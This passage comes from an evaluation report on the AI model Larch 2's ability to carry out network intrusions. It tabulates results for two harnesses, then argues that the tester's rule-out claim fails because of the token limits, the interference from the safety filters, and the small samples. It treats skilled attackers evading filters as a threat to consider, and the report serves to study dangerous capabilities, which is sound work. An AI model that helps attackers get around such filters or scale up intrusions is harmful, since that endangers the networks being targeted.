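| Solved, all tasks | 96 of 180, or 53% (95% interval 41–65) | 81 of 180, or 45% (33–57) |
| Solved, long tasks | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stopped by the token limit | 14 of the 30 long attempts | 8 of the 30 long attempts |
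| Score at half the budget | 49% | 43% |
| Cost | $900; about $9 for an attempt that used every token | $1,300; about $12 for such an attempt |
| Vendor's role | Checked the draft for confidential details, requested no changes | Same |
| End date | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model changes or a better harness appears | Same |

### Judging the rule-out claim

Suppose the tester concludes that Larch 2 can't complete intrusions that would take an expert more than eight hours, even for a skilled attacker with API access. That conclusion may be unsound even though the report is complete.

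A skilled attacker would try to get around the filters, so the product runs are weak evidence about this claim. Filters interfered with 11 of the product's 30 long attempts. Without them, the product would have solved between 45% and 58% of all tasks, depending on how many of the 24 blocked failures would have succeeded. The simple loop's 53% falls within that range, so we can't tell from the report which harness brings out more of the model's capability.

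Of the 30 long attempts in the simple loop, 14 ran out of tokens, and the overall score was still rising at the limit, from 49% at 5 million tokens to 53% at 10 million. Repeating those 14 attempts with 50 million tokens would cost at most about $630 if cost rises in proportion to tokens, which is very little for a serious attacker. The tester also didn't use the model's maximum effort setting.

Thirty attempts are also too few, because thirty failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 9.5% on tasks like these. Three failures on any one of the ten tasks are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% on that task, so an attacker targeting one particular kind of network might still have a good chance.

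The report therefore doesn't support the rule-out claim. It supports only the narrower claim that an ordinary customer who doesn't try to evade the filters would rarely complete such an intrusion with this release and budget. To test the broader claim, the tester should repeat the long tasks in both harnesses with the classifiers off, at maximum effort, with 50 million tokens and many more attempts per task.
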